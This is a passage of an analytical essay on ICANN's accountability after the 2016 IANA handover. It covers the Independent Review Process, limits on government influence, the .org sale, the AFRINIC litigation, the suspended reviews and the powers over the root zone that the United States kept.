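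The cost of lawyers could easily keep people from using the process. ICANN pays the administrative costs, but claimants usually pay their own lawyers, a serious obstacle for a small non-profit. The Empowered Community has no money, so when it brings a case, ICANN must also pay the Community's lawyers and experts.

The IRP does not cover disputes about IP addresses or protocol parameters, for which the registries and the IETF have their own agreements with ICANN. It also does not cover disputes about who should run a country's domain, although this was one of the most sensitive matters under US oversight. A government that disagrees with ICANN over the transfer of its country's domain therefore cannot use the IRP.

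### The place of governments

The board may reject GAC advice if it explains why. If the GAC adopted the advice by full consensus, the board needs 60 percent of its votes to reject it, instead of a simple majority. With all sixteen directors present, that means ten votes instead of nine. The board and the GAC must then look for a solution that both can accept. If they find none, the board can still reject the advice after stating its reasons.

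The definition of consensus probably matters more than the small increase from nine votes to ten. The GAC writes its own operating rules, so a majority of governments could decide to adopt advice by majority vote. But under the bylaws, advice counts as consensus advice only if no government formally objects, so advice adopted over a formal objection would not be protected by the 60 percent rule.

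Governments could also have gained influence through the Empowered Community. If the board adopted a plan because of the GAC's consensus advice, rejecting it would take four votes, and the GAC would be unlikely to vote against its own advice. All four of the other participants would then have to vote for rejection, so any one of them could protect the plan by abstaining.

The drafters dealt with this by excluding the GAC from such votes, a rule known as the GAC carve-out, though the GAC may still give its opinion. Three of the remaining four participants are enough to reject the plan, so the government side needs two allies instead of one to prevent a rejection.

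The carve-out depends on whether the board determines that the GAC's advice was a "material factor" in its decision. A board that wanted to protect a decision could deny that the advice had mattered, although it might have to defend this denial in arbitration. The carve-out also does not apply when the board follows GAC advice that lacked consensus. In a vote to recall the whole board, it applies only if arbitrators have already found that the board broke the rules by following the GAC's advice.

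These rules make it hard for governments to capture ICANN through formal votes. They do little about informal pressure, which is how the US government influenced the .xxx decision in 2005. If the board gave in to a private phone call from a ministry, it would not be acting on consensus advice, so the GAC would keep its vote.

### The stress tests

The working group checked its proposals with stress tests, which banks also use. It imagined plausible crises, without considering how likely they were, and assessed whether the existing rules could handle each one and whether the proposed rules would do better. Where neither set of rules was enough, the group looked for a change to the bylaws. Drazek and colleagues count 38 tests, and Rosenzweig counts 37. The tests covered insolvency, operational failures, new laws or lawsuits, and failures of accountability to the community or the outside world.

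In Stress Test 14, the group considered what would happen if ICANN or NTIA cancelled the Affirmation of Commitments, the 2009 agreement under which ICANN held regular reviews of its conduct. ICANN had a reason to honour the agreement while NTIA controlled the IANA contract, but it would have much less reason once that control ended. If ICANN cancelled the agreement, nobody could make it hold the reviews.

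The group therefore required ICANN to write the reviews into its bylaws, so that it could not cancel them by giving notice. Three of the reviews, covering accountability and transparency, security, and the public register of domain holders, must take place at least every five years. A review of competition and consumer trust must take place after each new round of generic domains has been in operation for a year.

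Each of ICANN's constituent bodies taking part in a review may nominate up to seven people for the review team, and the chairs of those bodies select up to 21 members from the nominees. The team can ask for internal documents, and ICANN must justify any refusal. The board must consider the team's report within six months. It may reject any or all of the recommendations, but must explain each rejection in writing.

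The test exposed a weakness, and the solution removed it. But the reviews went into the standard bylaws, so the board could still suspend them by amendment, as it voted to do in May 2026. Stress tests are good for finding cases where no remedy exists, but less useful for judging whether people would use a remedy, because the people who design the safeguards also imagine how everyone will behave.

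### Are the thresholds too high?

BTW Media describes the thresholds as intentionally high, and one could reasonably object that they are too high to be of much use. The participants have very different interests, and the address registries care little about most disputes over names. Governments often need a long time to agree. When an action needs four supporters, two indifferent participants are enough to protect the board. NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) reported that the ASO declined in June 2026 to support a petition against the suspension of the reviews, after a consultation in which nobody from the registries' communities spoke in favor of the petition.

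Drazek and colleagues defend the thresholds, arguing that the community must be able to act without preventing the board from making prompt decisions. They report that no one had used any of the powers by 2022, and take this as a sign that the reforms were well designed. They believe the existence of the Empowered Community has encouraged the board and the community to deal with each other constructively. On this account, the powers work mainly as a threat, much as NTIA's power to move the contract did.

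That nobody used the powers is weak evidence for this view, because we would expect the same if they were too difficult to use. Better evidence would be cases in which the board changed its mind because it expected a petition to succeed, but Drazek and colleagues describe none. They also helped design the system. They concede that participants must be "continuously reminded" of their powers, which casts doubt on the idea that everyone has them in mind when negotiating.

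The threat of removal is most believable when one participant can carry it out alone. Seven of the fifteen removable directors were each nominated by a single participant, which can dismiss its nominee by a three-quarters majority. Those directors have good reason to listen to their nominators' complaints. The other eight were nominated by the Nominating Committee, and removing any one of them takes three participants.

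Whether participants would use the powers that require a coalition depends largely on the kind of misconduct. Four participants would probably unite quickly against a board that tried to move money to its friends or refused to leave office. They would be much less likely to unite against a board that postponed reviews or gradually expanded ICANN's mission, because few of these steps would anger four participants at the same time.

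## How the new arrangement has performed under strain

The root zone has worked reliably since NTIA gave up its role, and ICANN refused when a government at war asked it to disconnect its enemy's domains. ICANN's record on accountability is weaker. By late 2026, the Empowered Community had never rejected a board decision or removed a director. Companies that won arbitration cases against ICANN rarely got what they wanted, and the board had postponed reviews that the bylaws require every five years.

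The most delicate technical job came early, when ICANN had to replace the master key for the root zone's digital signatures for the first time. Resolvers that checked signatures but did not recognise the new key would have stopped working properly. ICANN planned the change for 11 October 2017, but measurements raised doubts about whether enough resolvers were ready. It postponed the change by a year, contacted the affected operators and then completed it successfully. According to Drazek and colleagues, the original timetable was aggressive because of pressure to finish the handover. The delay is good evidence that ICANN can be careful without an overseer, although everyone involved wanted the same result.

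### The sale of .org

In late 2019, the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org, to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Many non-profits with .org addresses objected, partly because ICANN had removed the limit on .org price increases a few months earlier. The buyer needed ICANN's consent.

The Empowered Community had no power to reject the transfer of a contract. Its participants could have asked for reconsideration, gone to arbitration or removed directors, but each was slow or drastic. On 31 December the ASO, which rarely concerns itself with domain names, asked to inspect ICANN's records on the sale to decide whether the community needed to act. Nobody had publicly used the right of inspection before. ICANN's general counsel refused, saying that the right covered only accounts and board minutes, which contained nothing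 about the sale. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* observed that the ASO's special right was in many ways weaker than ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy, which anyone can use.

In April 2020, California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, wrote to ICANN and urged it to block the sale. The board withheld its consent two weeks later.

Critics cite the affair as a failure of the new accountability rules. Drazek and colleagues consider it a success. They argue that the prospect of a community challenge "cast a long shadow over board deliberations", but they give no evidence from those deliberations, and they say the board conceded to the attorney general's intervention. The letter and the public outcry probably mattered more than powers that nobody had tried to use. The outcome pleased most of the sale's opponents, but it depended on an official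 elected only by Californians. Drazek and colleagues acknowledge the worry that people who lose an argument within ICANN may now lobby the attorney general instead.

### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, revoke the security certificates of Russian websites and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN could have carried out only the first request by itself, because other organisations issue security certificates and independent operators run most of the root servers.

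The main safeguards were ICANN's limited mission and its rule that changes to a country's domain must follow established policy. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying that it had no authority to impose sanctions and that it had been built to make the internet work, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working".

Drazek and colleagues call ICANN's refusal to remove Russia's domains appropriate. Removing .ru would have disconnected Russian hospitals, banks and opposition websites along with the government's, and given other states a precedent to cite in later wars. Ukraine could fairly object that treating both sides alike helps an aggressor, whose state media also use those domains.

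ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains is the best evidence so far on whether a country could be cut off, which critics of US oversight had long feared. Before 2016, the request would have put NTIA in an awkward position, because it approved root zone changes for a government that was itself sanctioning Russia. NTIA might well have refused too, but the handover meant it did not have to decide. Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, though, so the refusal is weak evidence of what ICANN would do if ordered to act by a US court or sanctions agency.

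### European privacy law

ICANN's contracts used to require domain companies to collect and publish the names, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses of people who registered domains. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made much of this unlawful, so companies had to risk either heavy fines or a breach of contract.

The handover's drafters had considered such a conflict in Stress Test 4. They concluded that the community could write a new policy or challenge the board's response, but that a challenge was unlikely to make ICANN defy a regulator. ICANN's board issued temporary rules that removed the direct conflict with the law, and the GNSO then began work on a permanent policy. The GNSO finished the first phase in 2019, but ICANN was still implementing the results in 2022. In a February 2026 briefing, ICANN still treated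 the handling of urgent requests for hidden data, such as those from police, as unsettled (ICANN, 2026).

Drazek and colleagues admit that ICANN reacted slowly. They defend the outcome because the companies avoided fines and no participant in the Empowered Community petitioned against the board. Their critics, including people dissatisfied with the remaining access to the data, can cite eight years of unfinished work.

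The conflict would have arisen under US oversight too, so it is weak evidence of whether the handover was a mistake. It is relevant to the old fear of government control, though, because European lawmakers changed one of ICANN's most important policies without a vote in the GAC or the Empowered Community. They could do this because domain companies wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

### The African address registry

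AFRINIC, the regional registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, is a company in Mauritius. Between 2013 and 2016 it issued 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. When AFRINIC tried to reclaim them in 2021, Cloud Innovation got a court order to stop it. Years of litigation followed, and a court put AFRINIC into receivership. After a board election failed in 2025, Cloud Innovation argued that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks AFRINIC serves.

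ICANN's new accountability rules offered no remedy because they do not apply to the regional registries. The dispute therefore went to the courts of Mauritius, where ICANN could only argue its case. The Supreme Court rejected objections from AFRINIC and ICANN and reinstated Cloud Innovation's petition to wind up AFRINIC, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* (November 2026). A judge familiar with the case expected it to return to court in February 2027, but no published order sets that date.

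The two sides also dispute who may vote. In June 2025 the court ordered AFRINIC to list Cloud Innovation as a member under company law, a status that can carry the right to vote and appoint directors. The entry did not appear on the official register until 9 October 2026, and the receiver demanded its removal on 29 October. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that AFRINIC relies on a later oral ruling in which the court described Cloud Innovation as simply a "resource member". Cloud Innovation replies that the receiver should have gone back to the court instead of copying the demand to the prime minister.

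Cloud Innovation says the dispute is about members' rights against an overbearing registry. Its critics say it obtained a scarce African resource and used it elsewhere. Measurements in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* link the company to 81 percent of AFRINIC's IPv4 addresses found outside the continent. This figure is relevant to the purpose of a regional registry but does not by itself prove a breach of contract.

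AFRINIC still functions to some extent. It has a board chair again and has proposed a new constitution. It has also announced a policy meeting in Cape Town for 18 November, with six draft policies on the agenda (AFRINIC, 2026). *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports that those present agreed to renew their involvement in managing the region's addresses.

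The handover did not cause this crisis, because NTIA never supervised how AFRINIC ran itself. But the registries bargained so effectively with ICANN in 2016 because they were independent, and AFRINIC's troubles show the risk of that independence, since a single national court could dissolve the body that keeps a continent's address records. In the meantime, the five registries cannot dismiss ICANN without AFRINIC's agreement.

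### Winning an arbitration case

Much of the argument over whether the Independent Review Process works is about four disputes. The claimants in two of them, over .africa and .amazon, filed before the handover, so the old rules applied. Only the two later cases are evidence of how well the stronger new process works.

| Dispute | Length of the arbitration | What the panel found | Outcome for the claimant |
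|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | 2013–2015 | The board had broken its articles and bylaws | A rival got the domain |
| .amazon | 2016–2017 | The board had not judged governments' objections for itself | Got the domain in 2020 |
| .web | 2018–2021, then a second case from 2023 to 2026 | ICANN had treated a losing bidder unfairly | Verisign got the domain after a confidential settlement |
| Price limits on .org and .info | 2020–2022 | The board had been too secretive and had left the decision to others | An economic study, but no price limits |

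DotConnectAfrica won its arbitration over .africa, but ICANN went ahead with another applicant. The company then sued, and the court held it to its earlier statement to the arbitrators that it had no right to go to court. Its founder, Sophia Bekele, recounts this in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She also lists .amazon as a failure, arguing that politics decided it. That case fits her argument less well, because governments in the Amazon region opposed Amazon's application, yet the company eventually obtained the domain after the panel told ICANN's board to reconsider.

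The dispute over .web took much longer. In 2016 a little-known company, Nu Dot Co, won the domain at auction for $135 million, which Verisign had secretly provided. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this broke the auction's rules. In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had breached its bylaws, but left the decision about the domain to ICANN's board. The board let Nu Dot Co's application proceed in 2023. Afilias, by then called Altanovo, started new proceedings within a day. A commentary in CircleID (2023) called this a delaying tactic, noting that the previous round had taken several years and cost millions of dollars.

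Altanovo withdrew its second case in July 2026, and .web entered the root zone that month, ten years after the auction. Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* suggests that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, but the terms are confidential. If so, Altanovo did gain something from arbitration, but from its rival rather than from ICANN.

The case about price limits is the clearest test of the new rules. In 2019 ICANN removed a 10 percent limit on yearly price increases for .org and .info, and the domain seller Namecheap challenged the decision the next year. The panel ruled largely in Namecheap's favour in December 2022. It recommended that the board hire an economist, consider whether to restore the limits and, if it chose to restore them, approach the companies concerned. The board commissioned a study and decided not to restore the limits.

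Namecheap went to court in Los Angeles. In 2025 the court confirmed the panel's findings, but then held that nothing was left to enforce because ICANN had considered the recommendations. Namecheap abandoned a second arbitration case that November. By then the price of .info had risen from $10.84 to $19, according to Domain Incite, while PIR had not raised .org prices.

An IRP ruling is binding only in a fairly narrow sense. ICANN has to accept the finding that it broke its bylaws, but if the panel recommends a fresh decision, the board can still reach the same result. Bekele (2026) argues in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* that a claimant can therefore win repeatedly and still get nothing.

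This limit has a reasonable defence. A company that proves ICANN treated it unfairly has not proved that it deserves the domain, and other applicants may have an equally good claim. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) records that the panel in Namecheap's case called the violations "procedural rather than substantive". If arbitrators handed out domains or set prices, they would be making policy for millions of people without answering to any of them. But this does not justify making a successful claimant bear most of the cost of years of delay. Panels could make a ruling worthwhile for the claimant by awarding compensation, without taking over the board's decisions.

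The standing panel was meant to make cases faster and more consistent, but ICANN took far longer to set it up than the drafters had expected. The board approved twelve members in January 2024, and ICANN (2024) announced their names on 23 September, almost eight years after the handover. Basic oversights can still happen with the panel in place. Bekele reports that a case about .persiangulf ended in January 2026, after eleven years, because someone noticed that the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018.

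### Reviews put on hold

After Stress Test 14, the drafters wrote periodic reviews into the bylaws, and the board has postponed three of them, on accountability, security and registration data.

| Review | Last final report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and transparency | May 2020 | Deferred in 2024 and again in 2025, then suspended |
| Security and stability | January 2021 | Suspended |
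| Registration data | September 2019 | Suspended |

In April 2024 the board deferred the accountability review for up to a year, saying ICANN needed time to carry out the previous review's recommendations. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) notes that this also delayed the other two reviews, because the previous reviewers had wanted the next accountability review to consider the future of both. In May 2025 the board extended the deferral without setting an end date and started a "review of reviews". A year later it approved a bylaw amendment that gave the suspension a legal basis.

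Under the amendment, the suspension can last up to 24 months, with a 90-day grace period. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculates that the next accountability report might not appear until September 2029, more than nine years after the last. The committee also complains that ICANN halted a broader trial review in May 2025 and still has not properly carried out 2018 recommendations on competition and consumer trust, and it suspects that ICANN is more interested in selling new domains.

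The board's supporters argue on practical grounds that volunteers, who do most of the work, were starting new reviews before ICANN had dealt with the old ones. The country domain operators described a worsening cycle in ccNSO's *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request* (2025) and wanted the community to pause and decide which reviews it needed. A group of community members published a draft plan in June 2026, which received 23 comments. ICANN's *Review of Reviews* (2026), a presentation of the group's work, proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's structure every fifteen, either of which could be deferred.

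ICANN's board missed its review deadlines and then changed the rule, which is the kind of conduct the rule was supposed to prevent, though a pause may well produce better reviews. The constituency of internet providers had already objected to plans to cut back the reviews, which it called the only practical accountability mechanisms left (ISPCP, 2020). ICANN did complete the second review of the IANA naming function in 2025, so not every review has stopped.

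### What the Empowered Community has done

ICANN's log of the Empowered Community's correspondence, which runs to the autumn of 2026, contains no rejection of a board decision and no removal of a director. The community first used its powers in 2017, when all five participants approved a new board committee. Since then it has confirmed directors and approved changes to the fundamental bylaws. In most years, its power to reject budgets and standard bylaw changes lapsed without anyone filing a petition.

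ALAC, the committee for individual users, has tried twice to use the community's powers, both times over the reviews. In June 2025 it asked the other participants to join a request for reconsideration. Nobody joined, and the ccNSO objected. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) describes the request as the first attempt by any participant to use these powers against ICANN.

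The GNSO's council did not vote before the deadline. In an email exchange titled *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration* (2025), one councillor thought it excessive to start up the Empowered Community over a "workflow issue". But the trademark lawyers' constituency wanted the council to support ALAC. This disagreement helps explain why reaching a threshold is so difficult. Each participant has only a few weeks to settle its own disputes before it can support anyone else.

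On 1 June 2026 ALAC petitioned the community to reject the bylaw amendment on reviews. *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (Wheeler, 2026), an email from ICANN's staff, confirmed that no other participant had supported the petition within the seven days allowed, so the process ended automatically. The petition never reached the public forum where directors would have had to defend the amendment.

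The community made the board retreat once, in 2024, without a formal vote. The board wanted to keep applicants for grants from ICANN's $220 million fund from using the IRP, so that the money would not go to lawyers. Its proposed amendment would also have made it easier to exclude other programmes later. Every community group except ALAC objected to the wider wording. In May, board member Becky Burr told the GNSO's council that the amendment was "not going to pass the Empowered Community", Domain Incite reported. By August, ICANN had narrowed it to the grant programme.

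A director said openly that the board was changing its plans in anticipation of a vote, which is the kind of evidence the 2022 account by Drazek and colleagues lacked. However, the amendment concerned a fundamental bylaw, while ALAC's 2026 petition concerned a standard one, where the board's change stands unless the community objects. The community has restrained the board when ICANN needed its consent, but has never organised an objection in time when consent was not required.

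### Restraint or weakness

Keith Drazek and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody had used the powers because no participant believed ICANN had broken its mission or bylaws. Drazek worked for Verisign, which was then a party to the dispute over .web. Their explanation was plausible at the time but no longer fits, because ALAC has since accused the board of violating the bylaws and could not get a hearing before the whole community.

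ALAC's defeats do not prove that the powers are useless. The country domain operators considered its complaint and disagreed, and a community that declines to fight over a delayed review may be showing good sense. ALAC (2025) itself accepted the first result but warned about the precedent. The harder problem is that the people who would have to enforce the reviews also carry them out. Postponing a review benefits them immediately and mainly harms users who do not take part.

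Bekele's criticism of arbitration is stronger. She writes that "process cannot become the remedy for the failure of process". She is not neutral, having lost a domain to a rival, but the price-limit case is independent evidence for her view. Restoring NTIA's contract would not obviously help, since DotConnectAfrica won its case but still lost the domain while NTIA oversaw the root zone.

The effect of losing NTIA's old threat is easier to see in the reviews. ICANN has needed only its own community to tolerate postponing them, and in 2025 and 2026 four of the five participants were willing to wait or did not respond.

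## What power the United States kept, and which objections remain

The handover ended NTIA's special role in the root zone, but the United States kept the powers that any state has over organisations on its territory. ICANN and PTI are California non-profits, Verisign has its headquarters in Virginia, and American organisations run most of the root servers. Congress, a court or the Treasury could therefore still interfere with the root zone. They would have to use general law, usually in public and against opposition, whereas NTIA only had to withhold an approval.

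### ICANN as a California corporation

Congress could pass a law ordering ICANN to remove a country's domain. ICANN and PTI would have to obey or persuade a court to strike the law down. If they obeyed, Verisign would sign the new root zone file as usual, and resolvers could not distinguish the change from an ordinary one.

The main obstacle to such a law is political. Congress has not passed one, and doing so would take majorities in both houses and would prove right every government that had called the United States an unsafe host. The clearest case of an official using ICANN's incorporation in California to influence a decision is the state attorney general's letter about the sale of .org.

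ICANN cannot easily leave the United States, because its board would need the Empowered Community's approval to change the articles that make it a California corporation. This rule reassured Americans who worried in 2016 that ICANN might leave, but it also entrenches the jurisdiction that foreign governments object to. A move would also disrupt the community's own powers, since its right to remove directors rests on California law.

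ICANN could instead stay in California but receive immunity from some US laws. Brazil argued for partial immunity in the working group on jurisdiction that continued after the handover, and formally dissented in 2017 when the group did not recommend it. However, immunity could prevent people with a grievance against ICANN from taking it to court. A broad immunity could have blocked Namecheap's suit in California, which it needed to confirm its arbitration award. It could also have blocked an antitrust suit that consumers have brought there against Verisign and ICANN, alleging that a financial arrangement between the two protects a monopoly over .com, according to Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly*.

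### The attempt to seize Iran's domain

Victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won large judgments against Iran in US courts, but Iran did not pay. In 2014 they asked a federal court in Washington to let them seize .ir, Iran's country domain, from ICANN. They also sought to seize the domains of Syria and North Korea. ICANN replied that country domains were not property and that it had no power to hand them over.

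The trial judge agreed that the claimants could not seize the domains as property under local law. In August 2016 the appeals court also ruled for ICANN, but on different grounds. It assumed for the sake of argument that a country domain could be property, then refused the seizure because it would harm third parties. ICANN's position depends on network operators around the world choosing to use its root zone, and they might stop if American creditors could take a country's domain. The US government supported ICANN in the appeal.

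This ruling is a reassuring precedent for any country with many internet users, since seizing its domain would cause the same harm. But the appeals court left the property question open, so another creditor could try again. The ruling also came two months before the IANA contract ended, when moving .ir to a new operator would still have needed NTIA's approval. A court ordering ICANN to make such a transfer today would not face that obstacle.

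### Sanctions

As an American organisation, ICANN may need a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US sanctions, to provide services to a sanctioned government or company. If the Treasury refused a licence for a change to a country's domain, the existing entry would stay in the root zone, but the operator could not update it. This would have little effect until the operator had to replace its servers. The entry would then point to machines that no longer worked, and the domain would gradually fail.

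The Treasury has often exempted ordinary internet services from sanctions. In April 2022, for example, it issued a general licence for internet communications involving Russia that expressly covered domain name registration. But the Treasury can withdraw such a licence, and ICANN has no right to one. The working group on jurisdiction recommended that ICANN seek general licences for its own work so it would not have to apply case by case.

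The Treasury is not known to have used a licence to disable a country's domain. Sanctions are still probably the most realistic of the remaining channels, because the executive can tighten them without a new law and could refuse a licence simply by delaying its decision for a long time.

### The agreement over .com

The Commerce Department also kept its older agreement with Verisign, which now concerns .com. No other generic domain has anything like it, as ICANN (2024) explained to its board. The department's present powers come from NTIA's *Amendment Thirty-Five* (2018), which limits them to certain terms in Verisign's contract with ICANN:

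- the maximum wholesale price
- the ban on Verisign selling .com names directly to the public
- technical performance and security
- the conditions for renewing or ending the contract
- the public register of domain holders, unless ICANN's own policies require the change

Verisign needs the department's written approval to change any of these, and the department may not withhold it unreasonably. Under an earlier version, the department had sole discretion over approval. The amendment also let ICANN and Verisign agree to price rises of up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of every six-year period, which compounds to about 31 percent.

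In 2024 NTIA tried to use the agreement to lower .com prices, which it believed would serve the public. It negotiated with Verisign for months, but acknowledged in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that the two could not agree. Either side can block an amendment. NTIA could have declined to renew, but Verisign would then have kept .com under its contract with ICANN, free of the department's restrictions. The agreement therefore renewed automatically for six years. On 1 November 2026 the standard wholesale price rose from $10.26 to $10.97, according to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026).

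*A Call for .Com-petition*, by the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, argues that the 2018 amendment gave up much of the government's oversight. It estimates Verisign's profit at $6.73 on a price of $10.26. Even if that estimate is off, the agreement is a weak tool even for the purpose it still has, and it gives the department no say over other countries' domains.

American courts have far more power over .com than the Commerce Department does, because they can order Verisign to redirect individual names. In June 2021 the Department of Justice seized 33 websites used by a sanctioned Iranian broadcasting union, including presstv.com. Press TV, an Iranian state channel, stayed online at its .ir address. The United States can take a .com name from a foreign owner fairly easily, and the handover did not affect this power. The United States has never removed another country's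 domain from the root zone to take a name.

### The root servers

Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are American, including NASA and two parts of the Department of Defense. These nine run ten of the thirteen server identities, which are lettered A to M. The other three organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

Washington could order its own agencies to switch off their servers or publish an altered list, but neither would achieve much. Resolvers that got no answer would try another identity, and those that check digital signatures would reject a list that Verisign had not signed. Most identities also consist of many machines in many countries. The United States is not known to have tried either, and it would have little reason to. An order to ICANN or Verisign would change the list at its source, with a valid signature, and all thirteen identities would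 normally copy it. The foreign operators could refuse to copy it, but they would risk splitting the root.

### What governments said in 2025

The UN General Assembly finished its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society on 17 December 2025, adopting the final text by consensus. Consensus nearly failed. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that, five days earlier, governments had challenged 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs and the United States had said it could not support the document. American technology organisations then urged the State Department to keep backing the multistakeholder approach. The United States did not ask for a vote, but it objected to international organisations "setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

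The governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Some had wanted to add a track in which governments would negotiate recommendations. The governments compromised by inviting the forum to arrange a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. CircleID's list of the governments' objections does not include American control of the root zone, which was first on the UN working group's list in 2005.

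Russia welcomed the text but rejected several paragraphs on human rights and information integrity. CircleID lists it among the governments that dislike leaving critical internet resources to non-governmental bodies. RCC, an association of communications authorities from Russia and other former Soviet states, presents the outcome as support for a multilateral approach to internet governance. CircleID sees the same document as a victory for the multistakeholder approach. It counted 51 references to that approach or to stakeholders, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda. The count proves little, but the document was evidently vague enough to allow both readings.

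**China** and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, issued a joint statement in which they regretted that the language on dialogue among governments had been weakened. A joint statement is only a rough guide to China's own view, but China was more specific in the strategy it published in March 2017. Five months after the handover, China still called for ICANN to become a truly independent international institution, so NTIA's departure had not satisfied it.

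**India** welcomed the permanent forum and accepted the multistakeholder approach there, but emphasised the primary role of states in global decision-making.

**Brazil** supported the permanent forum too, and the guidelines for multistakeholder decisions that a second NETmundial conference adopted in São Paulo in 2024. In the statement transcribed in Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025), it insisted that states may regulate what happens online but did not mention ICANN. Its known objection to ICANN is the jurisdiction objection it raised in 2017.

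**European Union members** were the most satisfied of these governments. Denmark argued that the multistakeholder model protects the internet from fragmentation and state-controlled alternatives, according to the summary of the previous day's debate in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Austria and Italy, which endorsed the EU's statement, also praised the model.

The sharpest complaints about American power concerned sanctions. Cuba said the US embargo kept it from acquiring technology, and Iran wanted a concrete mechanism against measures that cut countries off from digital infrastructure. The Group of 77 and China thought the text was too weak on this point. The United States replied that sanctions were lawful and effective. Governments that once worried about needing NTIA's approval could now reasonably worry about Treasury sanctions.

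### How much confidence ICANN inspires

Diplomats' statements show little about what other people think of ICANN. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) measured its descriptive legitimacy, meaning how much confidence people had in it. Between October 2018 and July 2019 they interviewed 467 insiders: all 30 people who served on the board between 2015 and 2018, 132 staff and 305 community participants. They also interviewed 62 "informed outsiders", who were active in internet governance but not in ICANN. Respondents rated their confidence in the "current workings of ICANN overall" from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

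| Group | Average confidence, 0–4 |
|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 3.11 |
| Board | 3.00 |
| Community participants | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 |
| Insiders from East, Southeast and South Asia | 2.83 |
| Insiders from sub-Saharan Africa | 2.72 |
| Insiders from Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.69 |
| Insiders from Oceania | 2.60 |
| Insiders from North America | 2.51 |
| Insiders from the Middle East and North Africa | 2.46 |
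| Insiders from Europe | 2.42 |
| Insiders from Russia and Central Asia | 2.05 |

People less central to ICANN had less confidence in it. More surprisingly, participants from poorer regions had slightly more confidence than those from Europe and North America, though most regional differences were small. Russia and Central Asia scored significantly lower than every other region, but that average comes from a small sample because few people from there take part in ICANN.

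A separate survey covered 860 leaders from six countries and from international organisations. They worked in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, but not on internet policy. Half of them gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest rated their confidence in it at an average of 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth among fourteen global institutions, slightly behind the United Nations and ahead of the World Bank. Confidence was highest among leaders in the United States (1.93), Russia (1.91) and Brazil (1.86), followed by Germany (1.64), and was much lower in South Africa (1.29) and the Philippines (1.27).

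The low scores from South Africa and the Philippines suggest that ICANN's good results among African and Asian insiders do not extend far beyond its meetings. Jongen and Scholte suggest this may be because ICANN has spent heavily since 2012 on support for participants from underrepresented regions. Russia's high score is hard to interpret because more than half of the Russian leaders gave no opinion.

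Insiders also had much more confidence in ICANN (2.54) than in the International Telecommunication Union (1.50). The informed outsiders also had more confidence in ICANN (2.18 to 1.71), but they were regulars at the Internet Governance Forum and so probably favoured the multistakeholder model already. The surveys are decent evidence that ICANN has moderate support among people who know it. They cannot show that the handover increased this support, because nobody had asked the same questions before 2016. They were also done before the board's decisions to postpone its accountability reviews.

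### Who gained from the state's departure

Some critics argue that the handover merely passed power from one government to the companies and well-funded specialists who can afford to take part. Lu Heng, who runs the internet address company LARUS, makes a version of this argument in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* (July 2026). He writes that being affected by a decision is different from having authorised it. ICANN's 85th public meeting had 2,195 participants, with an average of 47 per session, and he denies that such a gathering has a mandate from billions of users. Lu has an interest in the question because he is also behind Cloud Innovation, the company fighting AFRINIC in court, though this does not affect the attendance figures.

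Others accept much of this description. The UN review's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* acknowledges that developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in digital governance. Jongen and Scholte note that Europeans and North Americans are a large majority at ICANN's meetings, and that the participants who speak for ordinary users select themselves and have little systematic contact with the public. Domain companies' fees also provide most of ICANN's income, which gives ICANN a reason to keep those companies happy.

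ICANN's defenders reply that no single group can control it. CircleID (2023), for instance, credits ICANN with an open, bottom-up process that is "not perfect" but has improved a lot. Domain companies have only a share in one of the Empowered Community's five votes, so they cannot remove the board or reject a budget alone. They also do not seem especially pleased with ICANN, which they rated 2.45 in the 2018–2019 survey, about the same as civil society (2.39) and slightly lower than government participants (2.58). These ratings are only weak evidence against capture, because a powerful group can still be dissatisfied, and people who felt powerless may have stopped attending.

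Insiders see the inequality. A later paper, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), found that participants' views of it had little connection with their confidence in ICANN. Slides on the research, published by ICANN (2023), mention one exception, inequality between rich and poor regions. The paper concludes that ICANN's policy elites are unlikely to make equality a priority in practice. That should worry the defenders, since the people best placed to correct the imbalance tolerate it.

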